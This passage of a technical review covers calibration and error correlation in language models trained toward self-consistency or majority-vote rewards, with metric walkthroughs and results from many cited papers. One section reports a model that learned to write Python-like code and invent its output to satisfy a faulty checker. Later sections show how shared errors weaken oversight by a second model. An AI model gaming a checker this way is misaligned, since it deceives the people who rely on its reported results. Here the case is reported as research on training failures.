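Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Chain of Guidance raised accuracy by 0.8 points and the share of pairs with both answers correct by 2.2 points. Compared with the original model, it slightly increased the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer, which lowered the highest consistency possible under exact matching from 65.4% to 63.2%.

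The automated consistency score nevertheless rose, from 0.218 to 0.265. It measures whether one answer logically implies the other, which is in some ways a stricter test than whether both are correct. Before training, the score was only 0.218 even though both answers were correct in 32.6% of pairs, so many of those pairs must have received low scores. The increase could come from more correct answers, more similar wording or more pairs that agree on a wrong answer. The hand labels can't separate these causes because nobody recorded which wrong answers matched. The test also covered only about 82 questions, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

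### Why comparing different models doesn't settle the question

More consistent models are not always more accurate. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five rewordings of each question. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller models.

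The researchers suggest that weak models may repeat an answer regardless of the wording, but say this doesn't explain why the models that change their answers least are also wrong more often. Six of the small models probably chose the same option number every time, like the imaginary model that answers "1" to everything, which could explain the link. These six had almost identical accuracy on every benchmark, always close to the 25% expected from guessing, and models making different mistakes would be unlikely to match so closely.

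A model with high accuracy must also have high consistency. If it is right 95% of the time, at least 90% of its pairs must have both answers correct. This accounts for some of the positive correlation between accuracy and consistency among large models.

Neither correlation measures what happens when training makes one model more consistent. The large models differ in size, training data and much else, and whatever made some of them more accurate may also have made them more consistent. Consistency training can raise agreement without those other changes, so the correlation can be misleading. Elazar and colleagues found correlations of 0.67 to 0.82 between accuracy and consistency across types of fact, depending on the model. Yet when they trained BERT for consistency alone, consistency rose by 22.6 points and accuracy fell by 28.7.

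## What does calibration show that accuracy does not?

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Two models can make the same number of mistakes, but a user can catch more of them from a model that gives its wrong answers with low confidence than from one that gives them with high confidence.

### Measuring confidence and calibration

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, list the usual ways to measure confidence:

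- Token probability combines the probabilities of the tokens in a response. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68 if the researcher multiplies them and 0.88 if the researcher averages them.
- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes itself, such as "90% sure".
- Majority share also works as a measure of confidence. In the squares example, it gives the answer 8 a confidence of 0.625.

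These measures can differ for the same answer, so a model may be well calibrated by one and badly calibrated by another. Majority share is compared with the accuracy of the majority answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as calibrated if, for example, its majority answer is right on 70% of the questions where that answer gets 70% of the vote.

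Suppose a model answers ten questions. Its confidence is 0.9 on five of them, and it gets four of those five right. Its confidence is 0.6 on the other five, and it gets two of those right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) · |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

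Here it is 0.5 · |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 · |0.4 − 0.6|, or 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence c and the outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (c − z)²

A right answer given with confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The total for the ten answers is 2.25, so the score is 0.225. Lower is better for both measures.

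AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) gives the standard formula, which counts a tie as half. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the two tie in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Chance would give 0.5.

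### The level of confidence and the ranking of answers

Confidence can be too high or too low overall, and it can fail to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The table shows the same ten answers with different confidence values.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the first five, 0.6 on the rest | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 on the first five, 0.4 on the rest | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
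| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 on all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The second row corrects the level of confidence in the first but keeps the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. A constant confidence of 0.6 also has no calibration error, but it doesn't indicate which four answers are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report AUROC alongside ECE for this reason in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The Brier score depends on both level and order, so a change in it doesn't show which one changed.

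Temperature scaling can correct a model's overall level of confidence. For a yes/no question, it divides the log odds of the answer by a constant T, which the researcher usually fits on labelled questions. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't repair a poor ranking.

### What happens as the votes become unanimous

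If majority-vote training brings the majority share to 1 on every question, every answer falls in the same bin, with confidence 1 and accuracy A. ECE and the Brier score are then both 1 − A, and AUROC is 0.5, as in the last row of the table.

The error can be large well before that point, because ECE is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. If the average majority share is 0.95 and 60% of majority answers are right, ECE is at least 0.35.

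The next table adds ECE to the earlier example of models A and B, whose leading answers are right on 60% and 30% of questions.

| Full updates | Majority share, both models | ECE, model A | ECE, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Limit | 100% | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The vote's accuracy never changes in either model. Model A's calibration improves at first because a 40% share was too low for answers that were right 60% of the time. Real models can start out underconfident in the same way. In a study by Nakkiran and colleagues, pretrained models reasoned through grade-school mathematics problems, and their most common answer was almost always right but often led by only a small margin.

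Without step-by-step reasoning, nearly all the pretrained models they tested were well calibrated by majority share. They argue that pretraining tends to produce this calibration because it rewards accurate text prediction. If a model gives its leading answers 70% of the time but they are right only 60% of the time, moving some probability to other answers would improve its predictions. A majority-vote reward doesn't encourage this correction, because moving probability away from the leading answer lowers the reward.

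Questions are also hard to rank by confidence when their votes are unanimous. In the formula of He and colleagues, each full update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by the same factor, so the order of questions by the probability of their leading answer stays the same. Suppose that probability starts at 90% on one question and 40% on another. After six updates with β = 1, both are above 99.6%. A sample of 32 rollouts would be unanimous 99% of the time on the first question and 89% on the second, so the vote would rarely distinguish them.

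This matters to anyone who uses split votes to decide which answers to check. Here is a hypothetical example with 200 questions:

| Majority answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 76 | 112 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 4 | 68 |
| Split vote, right | 44 | 8 |
| Split vote, wrong | 76 | 12 |

Accuracy is 60% both before and after training. Checking every split vote would have caught 76 of the 80 mistakes before training, but only 12 afterwards. If we measure confidence by whether the vote was unanimous, AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.54.

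Models can repeat the same wrong answer even without consistency training. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a difficult science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi cites a test of semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers vary. Semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.88 when the samples disagreed, but only 0.46 when every sample repeated the error.

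### Calibration after majority-vote training

Researchers have published few calibration measurements from majority-vote training, and most describe only the finished model. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *TTCL*. They tested released models that had learned from majority votes on competition mathematics problems, and measured confidence as average token probability.

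| Model and test | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 60.6% → 78.2% | 0.911 → 0.962 | 0.305 → 0.180 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 58.8% → 72.6% | 0.935 → 0.956 | 0.347 → 0.230 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 35.2% → 42.0% | 0.866 → 0.890 | 0.514 → 0.470 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3% → 7.5% | 0.912 → 0.937 | 0.778 → 0.862 |

On MATH-500, ECE fell even though all three models became more confident. In every row, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, apart from rounding, so all of the error is overconfidence. For Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH-500, accuracy rose by 0.176 and mean confidence by only 0.051, so ECE fell by 0.125.

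An overconfident model's expected calibration error (ECE) can't exceed 1 − accuracy, so the maximum also falls as accuracy rises. Qwen3-8B-Base's ECE went from 77% of the maximum to 83%, so by that standard its calibration got worse.

Ma and colleagues use positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Suppose a model gives half its answers with confidence 0.5 and gets 70% of them right. It gives the other half with confidence 0.95 and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.275 and its positive calibration error is 0.175. Training then raises the two confidence levels to 0.7 and 0.98 without changing any answers. ECE falls to 0.19 because the first half is now calibrated, but positive calibration error rises to 0.19.

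This measure doesn't completely remove the effect of accuracy. When every bin is overconfident, it equals ECE and falls just as much when accuracy rises. It would therefore give the same values as ECE for the models in the table.

We also can't tell from the table whether the models are still more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, because Zhang and colleagues don't report AUROC for them. *RESTRAIN* (2025) offers some evidence from a different label-free method, which gives weight to other answers as well as the most common one. After 510 updates, the probability that the majority answer was right still fell almost linearly as its vote count fell. A split vote was therefore still a useful sign at that stage that the answer might be wrong, though this might not hold under ordinary majority-vote training.

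*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for low entropy, which means concentrating its probabilities on a few tokens. The paper acknowledges that the model can be confidently wrong, but calls the model "well-calibrated overall" because confidence correlates with accuracy. That correlation means that more confident answers tend to be right more often, but doesn't establish that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B-Base after training with an entropy reward, its mean confidence on AIME 2024 was 0.960 and its accuracy was 14.2%.

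Training models to be consistent across paraphrases can improve calibration in some models and worsen it in others. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained guard models, which estimate the probability that a chatbot's response is safe, to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same response. Average expected calibration error (ECE) across six models fell from 0.273 to 0.242. The larger LLaMA Guard model's ECE fell from 0.256 to 0.183, but the larger Granite Guardian model's rose from 0.087 to 0.127, even though its accuracy improved.

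The Granite model had become underconfident by the end of training. The temperature that best corrected it was 0.57, and temperatures below 1 raise confidence. The training pulls scores toward a shared target that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas a majority-vote reward always pushes toward unanimity.

### Gold rewards also cause overconfidence

Training with gold rewards can also make a model overconfident, so overconfidence after majority-vote training may not come from the votes. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with gold rewards and tested it on AIME 2024. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also found that ordinary reinforcement learning with gold labels harms calibration. A gold-reward control run therefore needs the same calibration measurements as the majority-vote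 run, to show how much overconfidence the votes add.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes adding a Brier term for stated confidence:

reward = z − (c − z)²

A right answer given with confidence 0.9 scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at confidence 0.9 but only −0.04 at confidence 0.2. The paper reports that this scoring improved calibration while maintaining accuracy, but other researchers have had less success.

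*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a 437-update run with a similar reward, in which mean stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.121, when accuracy was 80.9%, to 0.222, when accuracy was 68.8%, almost entirely because accuracy changed. The researchers had done little tuning, so better settings might have worked.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier term, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. The model kept giving the same few high confidence values, and reinforcement learning can't reward lower values that the model almost never outputs. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

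Ma and colleagues got better results by rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Their model was about as accurate as one trained with ordinary gold rewards, and its average ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses gold labels to reward correct rollouts for agreeing with the others and wrong rollouts for disagreeing, which improved both ECE and AUROC. When the majority is wrong, a majority-vote reward instead rewards wrong rollouts for agreeing.

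### Self-training changes confidence more than knowledge

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* studies a training loop with no votes or rewards. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 factual questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its own answers. The new model then answered the same questions, and the researchers continued the process for five rounds. They tested each model on 600 separate multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose.

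The starting model had a mean confidence of 0.963 but was right only 57.3% of the time. Its ECE was 0.391, so almost any change that lowered its confidence would have looked like an improvement. The researchers therefore calibrated it first, using temperature scaling with labels (T averaged 10.5), and then applied the same temperature to the later models to see how far confidence drifted.

| Standard self-training | Start | After five rounds |
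|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Drift in confidence relative to accuracy | 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Accuracy and the overall ranking, as measured by AUROC, hardly changed, while confidence rose. But the model's most confident answers became less reliable, which AUROC didn't show because it weights all pairs equally.

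The researchers then tried to correct the level of confidence without using more labels. In each round, they chose the temperature that made the average entropy of the model's answer probabilities match that of the calibrated starting model. For every training method but one, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from refitting the temperature on labels.

The clearest example uses focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens that the model already considers likely. This improved the ranking but made the model underconfident. Entropy matching reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.147 at the original temperature to 0.094, close to the 0.091 achieved with labels. After the same correction, AUROC was 0.750 with focal loss and 0.699 with standard self-training.

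They also replaced half the model's answers with reference answers in each round. This reduced uncorrected ECE by 0.072, but the model became underconfident by 0.190 relative to its calibrated start. Keeping only the more confident half of its own answers produced a drift of +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half, though they tested this filter with only one random seed.

The main comparisons used three seeds and one small model, and the differences in AUROC were modest. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) likewise found that overconfidence grew with more iterations of three other self-improvement methods, and that calibrating the final model removed most of the ECE.

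Entropy matching may not work as well after majority-vote training. It restores a level of confidence that suited the starting model, which is reasonable if accuracy stays about the same. That level would probably be too low if accuracy rises from 60.6% to 78.2%, as it did for Qwen3-8B-Base, and far too high if the model collapses to a single answer.

### Using votes to train confidence

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that needs no gold labels. The model states its confidence in each answer, and the target for that confidence is the answer's share of the vote. For example, an answer with 20 of 32 votes has a target of 0.625. A separate reward for the majority answer trains the reasoning.

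Targets taken from the current model's votes rise as the model converges. The researchers show four AIME 2024 questions on which the model settled on a wrong answer and its confidence rose toward 1. To prevent this, they store the starting model's vote shares and move them only 1% of the way toward the new shares after each pass.

On AIME 2024, this reduced Qwen3-4B's ECE from 0.739 to 0.065 and raised its AUROC from 0.652 to 0.856, while accuracy rose from 20.4% to 28.3%. A comparison run that set the target to 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other reached a similar accuracy of 26.7%, but its ECE was 0.595 and its AUROC was 0.574. Training on the majority label alone therefore discarded useful information in the size of the vote.

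The method works less well when the starting model's answers to a question often agree but are wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that their training objective differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between an answer's vote share and its true probability of being right. Measuring that gap requires gold labels. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.330 after training, and its accuracy was 15.3%.

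The training targets also need to vary. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), nearly all the targets for a small Gemma model were high, so the best strategy was to state 95% every time.

### What to record at each checkpoint

Besides maj@1, maj@k and mean majority share, a trainer can calculate all of these from the same samples on the labelled stopping set:

- the number of unanimous votes that are right and the number that are wrong
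- mean confidence and its difference from accuracy
- ECE and positive calibration error
- AUROC, and accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) defines calibration bias as accuracy minus mean confidence, so a negative value indicates overconfidence. Calibration bias is more reliable than expected calibration error (ECE) on a small set of questions because random errors in different bins can cancel out in the bias, but not in ECE. With 174 questions spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.075.

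Confidence values need to be recorded at full precision. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, the starting model's confidence was at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 questions, so rounding would have created many ties and distorted AUROC.

The clearest sign of consistent error is that unanimous wrong answers become more common while accuracy stays flat. ECE based on majority share will then approach 1 − accuracy, and the AUROC of majority share will usually fall toward 0.5. If accuracy is rising, ECE may fall even as unanimous wrong answers increase, so their count is the better warning. If the AUROC of token probabilities holds steady while that of majority share falls, the token probabilities can still help identify doubtful answers, and recalibrating them may be enough to make them usable.

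## Are the remaining errors independent or shared?

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but differ in whether those mistakes cancel out. Independent errors go in different directions, so adding up the answers or taking a vote largely cancels them. Shared errors recur in the same direction across questions, samples or models, and they remain however many answers are collected.

Whether errors are independent or shared matters both during and after consistency training. During training, the wrong pseudo-labels for many questions all affect the same parameters. Afterwards, people may use a second model to check the trained one, which works only if the second model makes different mistakes.

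### How errors on different questions add up

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the majority answer was right on only about a third of the training questions, yet majority-vote rewards produced about 90% of the single-sample gain from gold rewards. The researchers explain this by looking at batches of questions instead of individual questions.

For each question, the training program calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the reward fastest. It adds up the gradients for all the questions in a batch and moves the parameters along the sum. With 64 or more questions in a batch, more than 99% of the change in the model's output on a question came from the other questions' gradients. The majority answer was wrong on 76 questions in the first batch, but the researchers estimated that the update would still make correct answers more likely on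 82% of them.

They then calculated two updates from the same rollouts, one with each kind of reward, and split the majority-vote update into two parts:

majority-vote update = λ · gold update + misdirection

If λ is below 1, the model takes a shorter step in the right direction, much as it would with a lower learning rate. Misdirection is at right angles to the gold update, so it moves the model somewhere that gold labels wouldn't. Its length relative to the gold update, R, depends on how well the label errors on different questions line up:

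R² = ε · r² · (1 + (εB − 1) · A) / (1 + (B − 1) · G)

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, ε is the fraction with a wrong majority answer, and r is the typical size of one question's error relative to a gold gradient. A is the alignment of the errors, and G is the alignment of the gold gradients. Alignment is roughly the average cosine between the vectors for two different questions. The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite vectors.

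The formula has this form because the sum of B unrelated vectors grows like √B, as in a random walk, while the sum of B vectors with a common direction eventually grows like B. The table gives R when 40% of the majority answers are wrong, r = 1 and G = 0.02.

| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors (A = 0) | Errors as aligned as the gold gradients (A = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
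| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.40 |

If the errors are independent, a large enough batch removes the misdirection, no matter how often the labels are wrong. But no batch size can bring R below ε · r · √(A/G) if the errors are shared.

The researchers measured both alignments in Qwen3-4B-Base before training. On questions with a wrong majority answer, the average cosine was 0.0066 between gold gradients and 0.0002 between errors. Random rewards gave a cosine of about the same size as the one between errors, so the errors had no detectable common direction.

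### The split-half comparison

Even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers used the cosine between two gold updates as the baseline, rather than 1. They split the questions randomly into two halves and compared the gold update from one half with both the gold update and the majority-vote update from the other. If votes were as good as gold labels for this purpose, the two cosines would be about equal.

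| Model | Gold and gold | Majority vote and gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

The last column estimates what the cosine would be with unlimited questions. The estimate is X/√(YZ), where X is the cosine between the majority-vote and gold updates, Y the cosine between two gold updates, and Z the cosine between two majority-vote updates, all taken across halves. Sampling error can push it slightly above 1. The 95% intervals all include 1, though they are wide for the Llama models (0.92 to 1.07 for the smaller one).

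The comparison leaves out questions on which every rollout was right or every rollout was wrong, because gold rewards produce no gradient there. On questions the model never solves, a majority vote can still reward a wrong answer. When the researchers included all 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but R rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The votes on unsolved questions therefore added a lot of movement that gold labels wouldn't have caused, but in no consistent direction.

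### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

To separate the number of errors from their structure, the researchers started with gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and reversed a fixed share of them in two ways. One method picked rollouts at random. The other picked them by length, taking the reward away from the longest correct rollouts and giving it to the shortest wrong ones.

| Rewards reversed | Corrected cosine, random choice | Corrected cosine, length rule |
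|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random reversals don't change the direction of the expected update because they affect right and wrong answers equally. With 20% of rewards reversed, a correct rollout gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so the expected update is 60% as long. The length rule favours short rollouts on every question, so its small effects add up. At 30%, the update points slightly away from the gold update.

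Majority-vote rewards were wrong for 7.5% of these rollouts and had a corrected cosine of 0.997. The corrected cosine was 0.982 for an off-the-shelf reward model, which favours certain kinds of response on every question, and −0.415 for a reward based on length alone.

These figures describe single updates, whereas Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran full training with a faulty checker on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. A checker that also accepted any response containing the word "Certainly" made accuracy level off early, at 64.3% in one run. When the checker instead accepted any response containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. The model had learned to write Python-like code and invent its output.

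A checker that accepted near misses equally on both sides of the right answer only made accuracy level off. An uneven version made fewer errors but caused collapse, so the error rate didn't predict these outcomes.

Too much random noise can also prevent models from learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that learning continues as long as the rates of false acceptance and false rejection sum to less than 1. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%, where the two rates sum to 0.6.

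Wrong majority votes also differ from random noise because they tend to persist. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) drew new noise each time a question came up, and notes that this doesn't represent a checker that keeps making the same mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes closer to majority voting because it replaces gold labels with a model's wrong answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy fell steadily as the share of these labels rose, and was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when they replaced every gold label. About 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were actually right, so labels that were all wrong may lower accuracy further.

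### If the errors cancel, why do models collapse?

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the majority-vote update after 20 steps of training contained 98% of the gold update and was 14 degrees away from it. It was much further off at step 10, which the researchers can't explain. Despite the closeness at step 20, accuracy on MATH-500 with a 64-sample vote rose from 0.747 to only 0.772 with majority-vote rewards, compared with 0.845 with gold rewards.

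One possible reason for the collapse is that small errors accumulate from one update to the next. Across nine checkpoints of the majority-vote run, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for gold gradients. The total error grew slightly faster than a random walk would. But the total gold update grew faster still, so if these trends continued, errors would matter less over time rather than cause a collapse.

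The errors must therefore become less specific to each question later in training. Training the model toward 44 on one question has little in common with training it toward 9 on another, but training it toward "1" on both pushes it in the same direction. Once "1" starts winning votes on many questions, as in the collapsed runs described earlier, the errors are shared across questions and resemble the length rule more than random noise.

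The run lasted only 26 steps, which was probably too short to show this, since runs that collapsed in other studies usually took hundreds of updates. After step 15, the spread of the model's token probabilities rose sharply, and the researchers didn't analyse that stage. They also trained only one model, from a family that improves even with random rewards.

Batch size may also contribute. The researchers estimate that the common direction in gold gradients outweighs the differences between questions once a batch has about 37 to 66 questions. Shafayat and colleagues used 16, so errors would have cancelled less well in their runs. But batch size can't be the whole explanation, since Ye and colleagues saw collapse with 128.

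The researchers also predict that errors will build up when a model sees the same questions repeatedly. This prediction fits the decline He and colleagues saw with 512 problems and about 38 passes. It does not fit the stable runs with 32 problems and 600 passes, where the votes probably became unanimous before the errors could build up.

Two other experiments suggest that wrong majorities do lasting damage to accuracy. In *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026), a model learns from solutions that reach its own most common answer. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition declined during training, but not when the researchers used gold labels to remove questions whose most common answer was wrong. That method trains on whole solutions instead of rewards, so its errors may accumulate differently.

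*TRUER* (2026) reports an audit of majority-vote training on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Late in training, 82% of the reward errors rewarded wrong answers, and the rest withheld rewards from correct ones. On questions with a wrong majority, rollouts with the winning wrong answer therefore outnumbered correct rollouts by more than four to one, leaving few correct rollouts for later training to reinforce.

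### When different models give the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To test whether models share errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) considers only the questions that both models got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer. If a question has k options and both models pick a wrong one at random, they match with probability 1/(k − 1), so the chance baseline is 1/3 for four options and 1/9 for ten.

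| Data | Models | Questions | Chance baseline | Average agreement when both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 0.127 | 0.423 |

Agreement was above the baseline for every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm. Models from the same company agreed more, but only by 2 to 7 points after the researchers allowed for other characteristics. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that also uses the models' probabilities for each option.

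The baseline assumes that all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, but they usually are not. Suppose 70% of a question's wrong answers go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the last. When both are wrong, two models that answer independently with these probabilities match 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 54%, of the time. Agreement above the baseline therefore doesn't show that one model learned from the other, or even that they reason alike. Whatever its cause, though, such agreement makes it harder to use one model to catch the other's mistakes.

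Some of the extra agreement between strong models could also come from which questions they get wrong. Two strong models are both wrong mainly on hard or misleading questions, while two weak models are also both wrong on easy ones.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, show how shared errors can limit the accuracy of a majority vote. They gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

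The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average accuracy of all 15 was 0.746. Someone without gold labels wouldn't know which model was best, so voting would be better than choosing one at random. But if 15 models with that average accuracy made independent errors, their vote would be right about 98% of the time.

Some of the shared errors came from faulty questions. Two of the hardest questions asked about a document that the models didn't have, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Faulty questions and incorrect gold labels make models look as if they share mistakes, so anyone measuring shared errors should check the questions that every model gets wrong.

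### Estimates and forecasts

Numerical estimates can be too high or too low, so averaging them could in principle cancel the errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models and split each answer's error into two parts: the model's average error on that question and the answer's deviation from the model's average answer.

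For the typical model, the average error on each question accounted for 90.6% of the variance. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by only 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. A standard formula converts the correlation ρ between answers into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

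With N = 30 and ρ = 0.906, the answers are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 of them would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent answers.

The researchers then ran groups of five copies of a model, gave each copy the other copies' answers, and had it revise its own. After two rounds of revision, the spread of the answers had fallen by 93%, but the part of the error that all the copies shared had hardly changed. Revision therefore improved consistency with almost no gain in accuracy, and without any training. Combining five different models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with separate groups of copies of each model, but didn't beat the best of the five. All the models were fairly small, with reasoning modes switched off.

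Correlated errors also limit panels of models that grade other models' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. However, *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) warns against relying on this effective number of judges alone. Replacing one judge with a separate check made the panel more accurate without measurably changing the effective number, because the check helped only where the vote was close.

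*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

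That correlation overstates how much the models have in common, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose half the events happen and two forecasters choose their probabilities independently at random, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, although their forecasts are unrelated. Correlating the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be more informative. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

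### What a second model's agreement is worth

Someone without gold labels might accept an answer only if a second model agrees with it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this lets a false claim through. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

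p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose half of all claims are true, and each model accepts 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. With one model, 10% of the accepted claims are false. The table shows what a second model adds if errors on true claims have the same correlation.

| Correlation between errors | Both accept a false claim | False claims among those both accept |
|---|---|---|
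| 0 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Even a moderate correlation between errors makes agreement much weaker evidence of correctness. When Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five datasets, up to 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false.

Choosing the second model from another family didn't help much. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's judgment from its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With another type, that rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% compared with 8.4%). The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from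 the same family.

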